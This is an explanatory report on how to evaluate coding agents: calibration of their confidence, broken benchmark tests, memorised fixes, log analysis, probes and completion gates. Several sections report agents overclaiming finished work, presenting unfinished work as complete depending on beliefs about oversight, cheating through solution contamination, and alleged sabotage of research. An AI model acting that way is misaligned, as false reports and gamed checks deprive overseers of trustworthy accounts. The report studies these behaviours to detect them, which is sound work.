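Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

The instruction to look for bugs sometimes helped the reviewer find a real fault. In one Open Library task, a patch that ultimately failed added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search index. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the reply, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

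But a reviewer can also improve its calibration by lowering every estimate. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for passing and failing patches. Gemini's fell by 5 points for passing patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that both models' estimates partly reflected the particular patch. With so few passing patches, however, neither difference was statistically significant.

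The bug hunt lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points). A simple correction can make such a uniform reduction without a second review. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to actual success rates, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt.

Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, as long as higher estimates go with higher success rates, so it cannot improve AUROC. GPT's corrected estimates would therefore have identified bad patches about as poorly as the original ones. An ECE of 0.01 is easy to reach if the curve is fitted to the same tasks it is scored on, so the error would probably be larger on new tasks. A developer using this correction needs a record of the agent's past estimates and results on similar work, and needs a new record when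 the model or the kind of task changes.

### How faulty tests affect measured confidence

These measures rely on the benchmark's verdicts being correct, but OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If an overly strict test rejected a correct patch, the study wrongly counted a high confidence estimate for that patch as overconfidence.

The assumption most favorable to the agents is that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that each agent failed all 30 with patches that were actually correct. The success rates would then rise by 30 points, to 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Gemini's estimates after the work would still be 25 points too high. GPT's would be 8 points too high and Claude's 4, gaps too small to distinguish from chance with 100 tasks. If the random sample contained 38 broken tasks, which is within the normal range, GPT's success rate could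 match its estimate of 73%.

This is an extreme bound, because several unlikely things would have to be true at once. An agent can write a wrong patch for a task even when its test is unfair. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient rather than too strict, and agents pass some broken tasks, as the benchmark's top score showed.

A general formula covers both kinds of grading error. Let s be the true share of correct patches, f the share of correct patches that the tests reject (false fails), and a the share of wrong patches that they accept (false passes):

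observed pass rate = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × a

Solving for s gives:

s = (observed pass rate − a) ÷ (1 − f − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' output. Both estimate the two error rates from a separate sample whose correct verdicts are known. The formula works just as well for tests if f + a is less than 1. If the sum is close to 1, small errors in estimating f and a cause large errors in s.

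The table applies it to Kaddour and colleagues' results. In the second row, broken tests reject every patch, but the agents solve the affected tasks as often as the others. The third row uses the same false-fail rate and an invented false-pass rate of 10%. The brackets show by how many percentage points the agents' post-work estimates exceed each success rate.

| Assumption | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
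|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts are right | 35% (38) | 22% (55) | 27% (34) |
| 30% false fails, no false passes | 50% (23) | 31% (46) | 39% (22) |
| 30% false fails, 10% false passes | 42% (31) | 20% (57) | 28% (33) |
| Every broken task hid a correct patch | 65% (8) | 52% (25) | 57% (4) |

Overconfidence therefore remains after any plausible correction, but its size is uncertain. For GPT and Claude, about 20 to 35 points is a fairer summary than the published gaps alone. In the extreme case, the method that looks best would also change, because Claude's average estimate when looking for bugs, 47%, would be 10 points too low and its ordinary review would be more accurate.

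Correcting the overall success rate is enough to correct the measured overconfidence, but the other measures depend on which verdicts are wrong. For expected calibration error (ECE), *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the success rate in each confidence bin, which requires only the average rate of wrong verdicts in that bin.

Wrong verdicts also pull AUROC towards 0.5. If they are unrelated to the agent's confidence, once one knows whether the patch was really correct, then:

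observed AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (share of passes that are correct + share of fails that are wrong − 1)

Under the assumptions in the table's second row, the tests correctly grade all of GPT's passes and 77% of its fails, so its observed AUROC of 0.58 would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.60. Even in the extreme case, the true AUROC would be about 0.65. Faulty tests could explain much of the measured overconfidence, but they explain little of the weak ranking unless the grading errors fall mainly on patches about which the agent was unusually confident.

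### Asking the same agent after every step

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had agents estimate their own chances of success on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting. They told the agents that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success at the task.

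All ten configurations were overconfident. As the agents became familiar with each task, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve with familiarity. The final estimates ranked tasks significantly better than the first ones in four configurations, all using OpenAI models. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

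The Sonnet models' rankings of tasks by confidence improved at first, then became worse than at the start. Their confidence initially rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which widened the gap between these and the tasks they would fail. Confidence on the tasks they would fail then slowly rose too, and the gap shrank. Several of the models ranked tasks much better again when asked to reflect on the submitted work.

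Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, whereas here it often rose. The set-up may explain the difference, since an agent that has just chosen a repair may judge it more favourably than a separate reviewer reading a half-finished log. The models and benchmarks also differed. In both studies, more information about the work often did not improve the estimates.

Overconfidence can reduce a model's earnings, as another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments shows. They offered models a series of nine small programming contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They chose the tasks so that each was equally likely to be one the model could or couldn't solve. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, and a perfect forecaster would accept half. GPT-4.1 stayed confident despite its failures and made almost no profit.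 Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the contracts and earned more, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

The models mostly accepted or declined in line with the probabilities they stated. They chose poorly mainly because those probabilities were too high, so a model with better estimates would probably have chosen better.

Late estimates can be much more informative in other kinds of work. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with publicly downloadable weights on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with no more than 0.60 for confidence halfway through. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence concerned an approach they no longer used. Li and colleagues recommend using the final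 estimate to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting a run.

An AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than any Kaddour and colleagues found for patches. This may be because a researcher who has found a page matching every clue has strong evidence of success, while a programmer can't see the hidden tests.

### Results for newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models at command-line work, with two small models. Each model read a task description and estimated its chance of success before attempting it. The researchers then ran up to 32 attempts per task, so they could compare each estimate with a measured success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

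On the 100 tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite, the average confidence estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2's gap is smaller partly because it solved more tasks. It solved about 73% of the TBLite tasks, so it could not have been overconfident by more than 27 points. Its Brier score of 0.21 was better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40, but estimating 73% for every task would have scored about 0.20.

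More capable models are not necessarily better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and a much smaller model on the same 300 questions in August 2026. Gemini answered more of them correctly, but its calibration error was 0.248, compared with 0.125 for the smaller model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses 200 multiple-choice questions, also found that newer models are not always better calibrated, although two of the models it tested had better Brier scores than the human tester.

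*AgentTime* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on forecasting how long a programming task would take them. Both usually overestimated the time. Giving them more information beforehand did not reliably improve the forecasts, and it made Sol's longer. An error in forecasting time is weak evidence of whether the same agent would misjudge its chance of success. None of these studies measured how the newest Claude, GPT or Gemini models forecast their own success on software work, so the gaps of 34 to 55 points found for the early-2026 models may not apply to them.

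### Training agents to predict their own failures

Test results can also serve as training data for better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to how the whole attempt ended. If c is the stated confidence and y the final result, the main part of the reward is:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

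This reward is 1 minus the Brier score for a single estimate. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states a confidence of c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so exaggerating lowers the average reward. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.79 if it says 30% and 0.43 if it says 90%.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on text-based household tasks, text adventures and simulated shopping. Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 on household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping. Training the agent on its own live attempts at household tasks lowered ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

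Some of the gain in AUROC may come from the length of the attempts. Failing attempts tend to be longer, so a late step suggests failure regardless of the agent's confidence. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the three kinds of task, beating the trained confidence on two of them. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's confidence was close to guessing.

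The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and this was apparent from its first step. Telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task remained hard. A forecast of which tasks the agent will fail could supply the starting probability for the calculation in the previous section, but it would be little help to a developer choosing between two patches for the same bug. Hathidara did not test the method on software repair.

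The results of training may also depend on how the model expresses confidence at the start. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models whose estimates cluster in a narrow range explore too few alternatives during this kind of training. If a model almost always says 99%, as Gemini 3 Pro did before its tasks, training has few lower estimates to reward. Teaching models to use a wide range of estimates first improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

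Other methods leave the agent unchanged and train a separate predictor. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) builds a simple predictor from features of the agent's whole run, and it beat the comparison methods on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the model's internal activity instead. The next section covers this approach.

Comparing attempts at the same task is easier once they are finished and a capable model can read the logs. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose among 32 completed attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task. The models saw the commands and their outputs, and were told not to trust the agent's claims. Random choice would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time, and perfect choice 85%, because some tasks had no successful attempt. GLM-5.2 picked one 64.6% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own work,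 54.2%. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, only one of the 32 attempts had worked. Qwen rated 31 of the 32 as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the correct one.

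## Can test results and logs show what an agent knew?

A passing test shows what the code did, but not how the agent arrived at it. The agent may have understood the fault, recalled a published fix, or tried one change after another until the tests passed. All of these can produce the same diff, but only understanding gives a developer much reason to expect success on an unfamiliar bug.

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that an agent that passes with a brittle patch has not shown the same competence as one that isolates the fault and recovers from failing tests. They found that many benchmarks record an agent's steps but score only the final result.

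*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) quotes the classical analysis of knowledge, in which a person knows something if it is true and they believe it with justification. Tests are evidence of whether a repair is correct, and logs are evidence of what grounds the agent had for it, but neither directly records what the agent believed.

### Passing by trial and error

Suppose each attempt at a repair has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, so:

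chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of passing the tests on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 41% in five attempts, 65% in ten and about 88% in 20. Someone who sees only the final passing result could mistake the agent for one that nearly always succeeds.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong patches. If an agent cannot solve a task, but each wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing the tests, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass.

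In practice, attempts are seldom independent. An agent can use an error message to improve its next attempt, as in ordinary debugging, or it can repeat the same mistaken idea. If a model averages 10% because it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, 20 attempts at each task will still solve only a tenth of them. Trial and error also works only if the agent can see the test results or somebody else picks the best attempt.

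### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

When a benchmark takes its tasks from public projects, the fixes are public too, so it is hard to rule out that an agent recalled a fix instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models had memorised some of SWE-bench Verified's fixes.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django had introduced it in version 4.1.

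To look for other cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

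Some published examples are stronger evidence than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the description and a fix to the pattern Django uses to check usernames, which is hard to explain without memorisation. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had removed. Those lines were in Astropy before the fix, so quoting them shows that Claude had seen the project's source, but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

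GPT-5.2 recalled the two lines that another fix adds to Django's login code to stop a login when the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines too early, before the code that looks for the login name under another label, such as "email". There, they would reject a valid login that used such a label. Although the model had labelled its answer approximate, the example shows that a model can recall the text of a fix without placing it correctly.

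A model that can recall a fix when questioned may not have used that memory while solving the task. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence that a model did, because the recollection appeared during the work. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had memorised. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Telling understanding from luck and recall

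Repeated runs help rule out luck. A model that passes a task in 60 of 64 fresh runs is not passing by chance, although it may be recalling the same fix each time. Repeated failure is also ambiguous. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each SWE-bench Verified task, then had engineers review 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, so failure on these tasks is often weak evidence of what o3 knew.

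Altering a task can help show whether an agent is recalling a fix it has seen before. For example, an evaluator could change the Django login task to require a specific error message when the password is missing. An agent that reproduces the published fix would fail, while one that understands the login code should adapt. Scores may also drop because the altered task is harder, so the evaluator should make similar changes to tasks the model is unlikely to have seen and compare the two drops.

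OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, which no model can have memorised as long as they stay private. These tasks cost more because experts have to write them. An agent may still recognise a familiar kind of bug in a new task, but that is more like a programmer drawing on experience than copying an answer.

Limiting attempts reduces the effect of luck. With a single submission and no access to the grading tests, the agent in the calculation above passes 10% of the time instead of 88%. But a strict limit on test runs would also prevent legitimate debugging, so in everyday work it may be better to allow repeated runs and report how many the agent used.

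The order of events in the log can also help show what an agent knew. An agent that reproduces a bug, traces the wrong value to one line and then changes that line had grounds for the edit before the tests passed. If it makes a dozen unrelated edits and runs the tests after each one, it is more likely using trial and error. If it correctly uses an unusual name that appears nowhere earlier in the log, that suggests it recalled the name.

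An agent may also look up an answer during the task. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the evaluation's designers did not intend it to have. If the agent searches for the published fix, the search command normally appears in the log, but recalling the fix from training leaves no such record. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its log-reading tool could have missed others.

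### Tracing what an agent learned by running code

Monperrus used the order of events to estimate how much of agents' code drew on something they had learned by running a program. In one session, an agent ran a short script that created a channel in the messaging app Telegram and printed the response. It then wrote a parser to extract the channel's identifier from responses in that format. The log shows that the agent had seen the format before it wrote the parser.

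To find such links automatically, Monperrus searched for distinctive tokens, such as long numbers and names like `channel_id`, and recorded where each first appeared in a session. Monperrus excluded tokens that agents had written in ten or more projects, because those probably came from the models' training. The analysis covered 24,957 edits to code or data files in 7,929 Claude Code sessions.

| Where the edit's distinctive tokens first appeared | Share of edits |
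|---|---|
| At least one in the output of a program the agent ran | 11.6% |
| In existing files printed through the shell, but not in program output | 31.4% |
| Neither of these | 57.0% |

Chance matches explain very little of the 11.6%. When Monperrus compared each session with program output from an unrelated project, only 0.12% of edits matched. Varying the threshold for common tokens from two projects to fifty gave shares between 7.2% and 13.5%.

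Monperrus calls 11.6% a lower bound because the method misses lessons that leave no token behind, such as an error handler an agent adds after a crash. The method can also overcount, since a name the model knew from training may happen to appear first in a program's output.

The paper also reports that at least 27.9% of the lines were learned by running code, but the true share could be lower because the count includes every line of an edit that contains one matching token. For example, a 300-line file that includes a single observed number adds 300 lines.

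Monperrus labels the last row of the table "prior knowledge". The row includes information from the developer's prompt and from files that the agent opened with an editing tool instead of the shell, so it does not measure what the model remembered from training. The method can therefore show that an agent probably learned a detail during the session, but it cannot identify a memorised fix.

Edits to tests contained observed values about twice as often as edits to other code (19.1% against 9.5%). The agents may have been recording what they had learned. But when an agent copies a program's output into a test as the expected answer, the test checks only whether the program still gives that output, which may be wrong.

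All the logs come from Monperrus's own agents, which worked mostly on research prototypes, and three quarters of the code was Python. Monperrus had told the agents to write tests, which probably raised the amount of test code. The logs are private, so other researchers can reuse the tools but cannot check the original data. Monperrus uses "knowledge" in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, for claims that exist on record whether or not anyone believes them, so the percentages describe where the code came from, not what the agents understood.

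### What a log shows about a false report

When an agent's report is false, its log may show that the agent had received contrary evidence, or that it had received no supporting evidence. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to let users choose a domain from a list. It changed one form, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place". However, the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still required typed text. The successful build was real evidence, but it did not support the claim that all the changes had been made.

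In a case from Smyth and colleagues, the agent had received evidence that contradicted its claim. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of a payments service, "not a sample", but its own record of tool calls showed that it had never opened 46 of them.

Neither log shows what the agent noticed or intended. For example, an agent might end its report by claiming that the work is complete because such reports usually include that claim, without checking it against the record.

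Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents overclaim, using a definition that does not require inferring intent. They did not ask the models whether they knew their reports were misleading. They list the lack of questioning afterwards among the steps they took to keep agents from suspecting a test.

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Overlooking a few files therefore cannot explain most of the false claims. They suggest two possible causes in training. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports because they could not tell claimed work from real work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to report unfinished work accurately. The researchers tested neither explanation, and under either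 one an agent might or might not know that its report is false.

Some false reports look more like mistakes. Some agents certified the faulty proof described earlier even though the wrong step was the only one without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have established, that the agents recognised a familiar argument and described the version they expected instead of checking the one in the file.

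A false statement is not enough to show dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) points out that many tests presented as measures of honesty do not establish whether a model knowingly says something false. Smyth and colleagues describe an alternative in which researchers first elicit a model's belief and then pressure it to contradict that belief.

Researchers can also ask an agent afterwards whether it cheated. *ALEval* does this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. *ALEval* acknowledges that a model can only fail or cheat on these tasks, so the results may reveal little about lies it would tell for its own reasons. The answer is also another claim by the agent, so an agent that falsely denies cheating could be repeating an honest mistake.

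A model's written reasoning is sometimes better evidence of what it knew, but often it doesn't mention the issue. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours in a shared online project. The organisers found many self-serving falsehoods, which they decline to call lies, but no case where a model wrote that it intended to lie and then did so.

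*Why do models task game* similarly found that models often wrote only something like "Let me summarize what I've done" before misrepresenting their work. In other cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro used rough calculations and excuses to persuade itself that it might have succeeded. A report written after such reasoning could be false but, in some sense, sincere.

Because the reasoning was often uninformative, the researchers also changed what DeepSeek believed about its situation. Its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all affected whether it presented unfinished work as complete. This is better evidence about motive than a log alone, since a fixed habit would not vary with the model's beliefs. The researchers do not claim to know what share of false reports such beliefs cause.

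### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of success or failure inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal activity or activations. Researchers can train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* trained probes to predict whether an agent would pass its tests. It used three small coding models, two from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, on tasks in Bash (a command-line language), SQL (a database language) and Python. The main method had four steps:

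1. The researchers fed each recorded run back through the model that had produced it and saved the activity at the end of each action, leaving out the final submission.
2. They averaged these records over the run and reduced the result to 64 numbers.
3. They trained the probe on some of the runs, using test results as the labels.
4. They measured its predictions on runs that they had kept out of the training.

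The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and averaged 0.76 across the nine combinations of model and language. A predictor based on patterns in the model's output probabilities over the run averaged 0.70, and one based on overall output probability averaged 0.55. The model's internal activity therefore contained some information about success that the simpler measures did not capture, although the probe did worse than the pattern-based predictor for DeepSeek on Bash.

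This doesn't show that the agent used the information. The probe is a separate program trained on test results that the agent did not have, so it can find a pattern that plays no part in the agent's decisions.

The pattern may also have little to do with self-assessment. A model has to represent the task to work on it, so its activity may show that a database question involves many tables or that the last command returned an error. Either could help a probe predict failure, even if nothing in the model represents "I am likely to fail". The study analysed one run per task for each model, so it could not test whether the probe distinguishes good from bad attempts at the same task. The labels were test results, so a probe trained with weak tests would also learn to predict false passes.

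To find out whether an agent uses the signal, researchers would have to change the signal while the agent is working. They could shift the activity towards the pattern that the probe associates with failure, and see whether the agent runs more checks or reports its results more cautiously. They would also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter the agent's behaviour. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* did not try this and only read the activity from stored runs.

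## How can an evaluation combine these kinds of evidence?

An evaluator can combine tests, static analysis, diffs and logs by matching each claim in a work report to the evidence that can check it.

### Checking one finished task

For a single task, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Split the work report into claims that can each be true or false on their own. Add any requirement from the original request that the report doesn't mention.
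2. Before running anything, write down which result would support each claim and which would contradict it.
3. Copy the delivered code into a clean environment that the agent can't edit, put back the project's original tests and linter settings, and run the checks there.
4. With each result, record the exact version of the code, the command, the tools and the environment.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown.
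6. Score the work, the report and the agent's stated confidence separately.

A language model can help split the report, as FaithDetector did. Restoring the original tests prevents the agent from benefiting from tests it weakened or deleted. The evaluator can also run the agent's new tests, but should list their results separately because those tests may share a mistake with the code.

Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the checking program and the environment as well as the version of the code.

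As with incomplete action logs, some checks can contradict a claim but not confirm it. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) gives an example from Loom, an open-source tool that helps coding agents search code. If Loom finds no caller for a function, it marks the claim that the function has no callers as "not established", because its index misses some indirect calls.

In the date-parser example, suppose the agent also says it is 90% confident that the bug is fixed. The evaluator's first round of checks might give these invented results:

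| Claim | Result on the delivered version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All 48 tests pass" | The original 48 tests run and pass | Supported |
| "No lint errors" | The linter stops because a plug-in is missing | Unknown |
| "Only the parser was changed" | The diff lists the parser and a new test file | Contradicted |
| "Fixed" | A test for 05/12/2026 fails on the old code and passes on the new; nobody has tested an American invoice | Unknown |

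The evaluator installs the plug-in, reruns the linter on the same version and finds no errors. Only a person can resolve the other unknown, so the evaluator asks the developer, who confirms that the company has American customers. The evaluator then adds a test that expects 12 May on an American invoice. The parser returns 5 December, which contradicts the agent's claim of "fixed".

The work therefore fails. Two of the report's claims are supported and two are contradicted, although the extra test file does no harm. The 90% estimate adds 0.81 to the total that the evaluator uses to calculate the agent's Brier score. If the agent edits the parser to handle American invoices, all four results no longer apply.

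### When the system declares the task done

In many set-ups, the agent decides when it has finished. A completion gate moves that decision to a separate program, which marks the task done only after the required checks run and pass. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent's own report can move work only as far as "outcome ready". The gate also has to be able to block the merge, because otherwise a reviewer's rejection is only advisory.

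*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) introduces Autopilot, a system that gates the progress of agents running unattended. A language model first turns the goal into a series of states, each with a check that a program can run. The agent works on one state at a time, and Autopilot moves to the next only when the current check has passed. A run ends in either DONE or STALL, which is not a claim of success.

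Deng proves a "no false success" theorem about such systems. Let G mean that the goal is met, and let gₛ be the condition that state s is supposed to establish. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Soundness:** if the check for state s passes, gₛ is true.
- **Enforcement:** a run can reach DONE only if every check along its path ran and passed.
- **Coverage:** if every gₛ along the path is true, G is true.

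The theorem is that if a run ends in DONE, the goal G is true. Every check on the path passed (by enforcement), so every condition is true (by soundness), and therefore G is true (by coverage). The proof doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. A check that wrongly fails can only stall the run, so it can't cause a false success.

The proof is short because it assumes most of what an evaluation has to establish. Ordinary tests can check enforcement, which is a property of the gate's own program, but soundness and coverage raise the same problems as in the earlier sections. The Django test was not sound, because it passed although `flush()` still did nothing. A gate for the date parser that checks only 05/12/2026 and the 48 old tests lacks coverage, and would mark the task as done while the program misread American invoices.

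In Deng's early trials, plans did not always cover the whole goal. One task asked for code that rejects several kinds of unsafe file path, but a weak model's plan checked only that the code raises an error, and the agent satisfied it with one line. Deng then added an auditor that compares each plan with the wording of the goal before work starts. A simple program looks for missing file names and requirements, and a language model looks for gaps in meaning. The auditor can still miss a plan that mentions every requirement but tests one wrongly.

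Deng compared Autopilot with two systems that lack this gate, Reflexion and StateFlow. Three models attempted 20 small programming tasks and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each model attempted each task five times per system, with a ten-minute limit per run.

| System | Correct, declared done | Wrong, declared done | Correct, not declared done | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
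| Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 32 | 928 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 199 | 674 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 6 | 488 |

(Deng's table gives 85 correct completions for Autopilot, but the success rates in the text imply 80, which also makes the row add up to 1,050.)

Autopilot falsely declared success in 0.95% of runs, compared with 8.10% for Reflexion and 25.05% for StateFlow. Among the runs each system declared done, 11% were false successes for Autopilot, 48% for Reflexion and 47% for StateFlow. On SWE-bench Lite, however, Autopilot solved nothing in 750 runs, and the five it declared done were all wrong.

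Deng credits the executed checks with the improvement over StateFlow, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. In 866 of Autopilot's 928 stalls, the auditor had rejected the plan before the agent did any work, so much of the improvement came from rejecting plans. In a smaller pilot, the auditor blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced correct work.

Whether a gate like this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false success does. Suppose a correct completion scores 1, a false success scores −c, and every other outcome scores 0. Autopilot then totals 80 − 10c and StateFlow 293 − 263c, so Autopilot is better once c exceeds about 0.84. c is probably higher than that for an unattended job that puts code into production, but it may be much lower for a developer who reviews every patch anyway.

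### Checking the state after an action

An agent that changes a live service can't rely on the reply to its last command. If the server carries out a request but the reply gets lost, the agent may see an error and repeat a payment or a message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) addresses this with postconditions, which are statements that must be true after an action.

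When a reply is unclear, the program waits and then reads the state of the service. It reports success if the postcondition holds, repeats the action if it doesn't, and checks again later if the state is inconclusive. Each attempt carries an identifier so that the server can detect and ignore repeats.

They tested this in 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72% to 20% for activating a customer and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. The comparison agents had instructions to retry without checking, so the gain over an ordinary agent could be smaller.

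The customer task also shows how a postcondition can be incomplete. The task required exactly one welcome message, but the published postcondition covers only the customer's status and activation time. At the highest fault rate, every run with the checking program counted as a success, although a fifth of them had duplicate effects.

The timing of a check matters too. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) studies a data service spread over several storage sites, where changes take time to reach every site. Before the agent starts, an operator specifies the required state and a 30-second deadline. A program outside the agent's session then reads the state every three seconds until the deadline.

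Seven models each tried eight times to delete a file from every site. The program determined that 16 of the 56 deletions failed to meet the condition in time. The agents reported 12 of these 16 as complete, and a single read of the state at the moment of the report accepted nine. Orzechowski and colleagues explain that such a read can catch the service in an intermediate state. When the task was to copy a file to another site, a single read accepted only one of the 23 attempts that missed the deadline, so whether a single read is enough depends on the action.

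In 20 of the 21 cases where an agent falsely reported that a copy had arrived, it had checked with at least one read first. In six cases, the read showed nothing at the target site and the agent reported success anyway. In four others, the agent mistook the total size of the folder for the size of the file.

Orzechowski and colleagues then used the program's verdict as a completion gate, with retries after a failure. Of 112 copies, half of them attempted under an artificial delay, 109 passed the gate, and later readings contradicted none of the 109. The gate raised the bill by 5% to 17% for the two models whose charges they recorded. The completion rate was far better than Autopilot's, but the tasks were simple and an operator had written the conditions. The gate checked only the number of bytes, so a corrupted file of the right length would have passed, and the later readings would not have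 exposed it.

Telling the agents the exact condition and deadline reduced missed copies from 23 of 56 to 8. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

### A case: does Claude sabotage machine-learning work?

In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath, wrote on X that Claude models "will try to sabotage the work at every stage" of research. Another user's post comparing training results from Claude and a rival model reached 1.2 million views. According to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), Anthropic's Edwin Arbus replied that the company does not train Claude to sabotage work. KIberblick also cites the software founder Drew Breunig, who warned against treating Claude's confessions as proof, because a model will apologise even for good decisions after a long, disappointing session.

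*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) tested the accusation without asking Claude about it. The study kept the model and tasks the same and changed only what it told the agent about its code. Some sessions gave only the task. The others added that the code would become training data for a new model, and some of these also said either that no human would review it or that a senior engineer would check every line. Zafar reports that the updated study covers 855 sessions.

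One task was to speed up part of a neural network by writing GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors. A session passed only if the kernel compiled, matched a reference on new random inputs and ran faster than the standard version. The other was to repair a planted bug in a script that trains a small language model. The harness reran the repaired script and checked that the model's prediction error fell within the range for a clean script. The agent's own account of its work did not affect either score.

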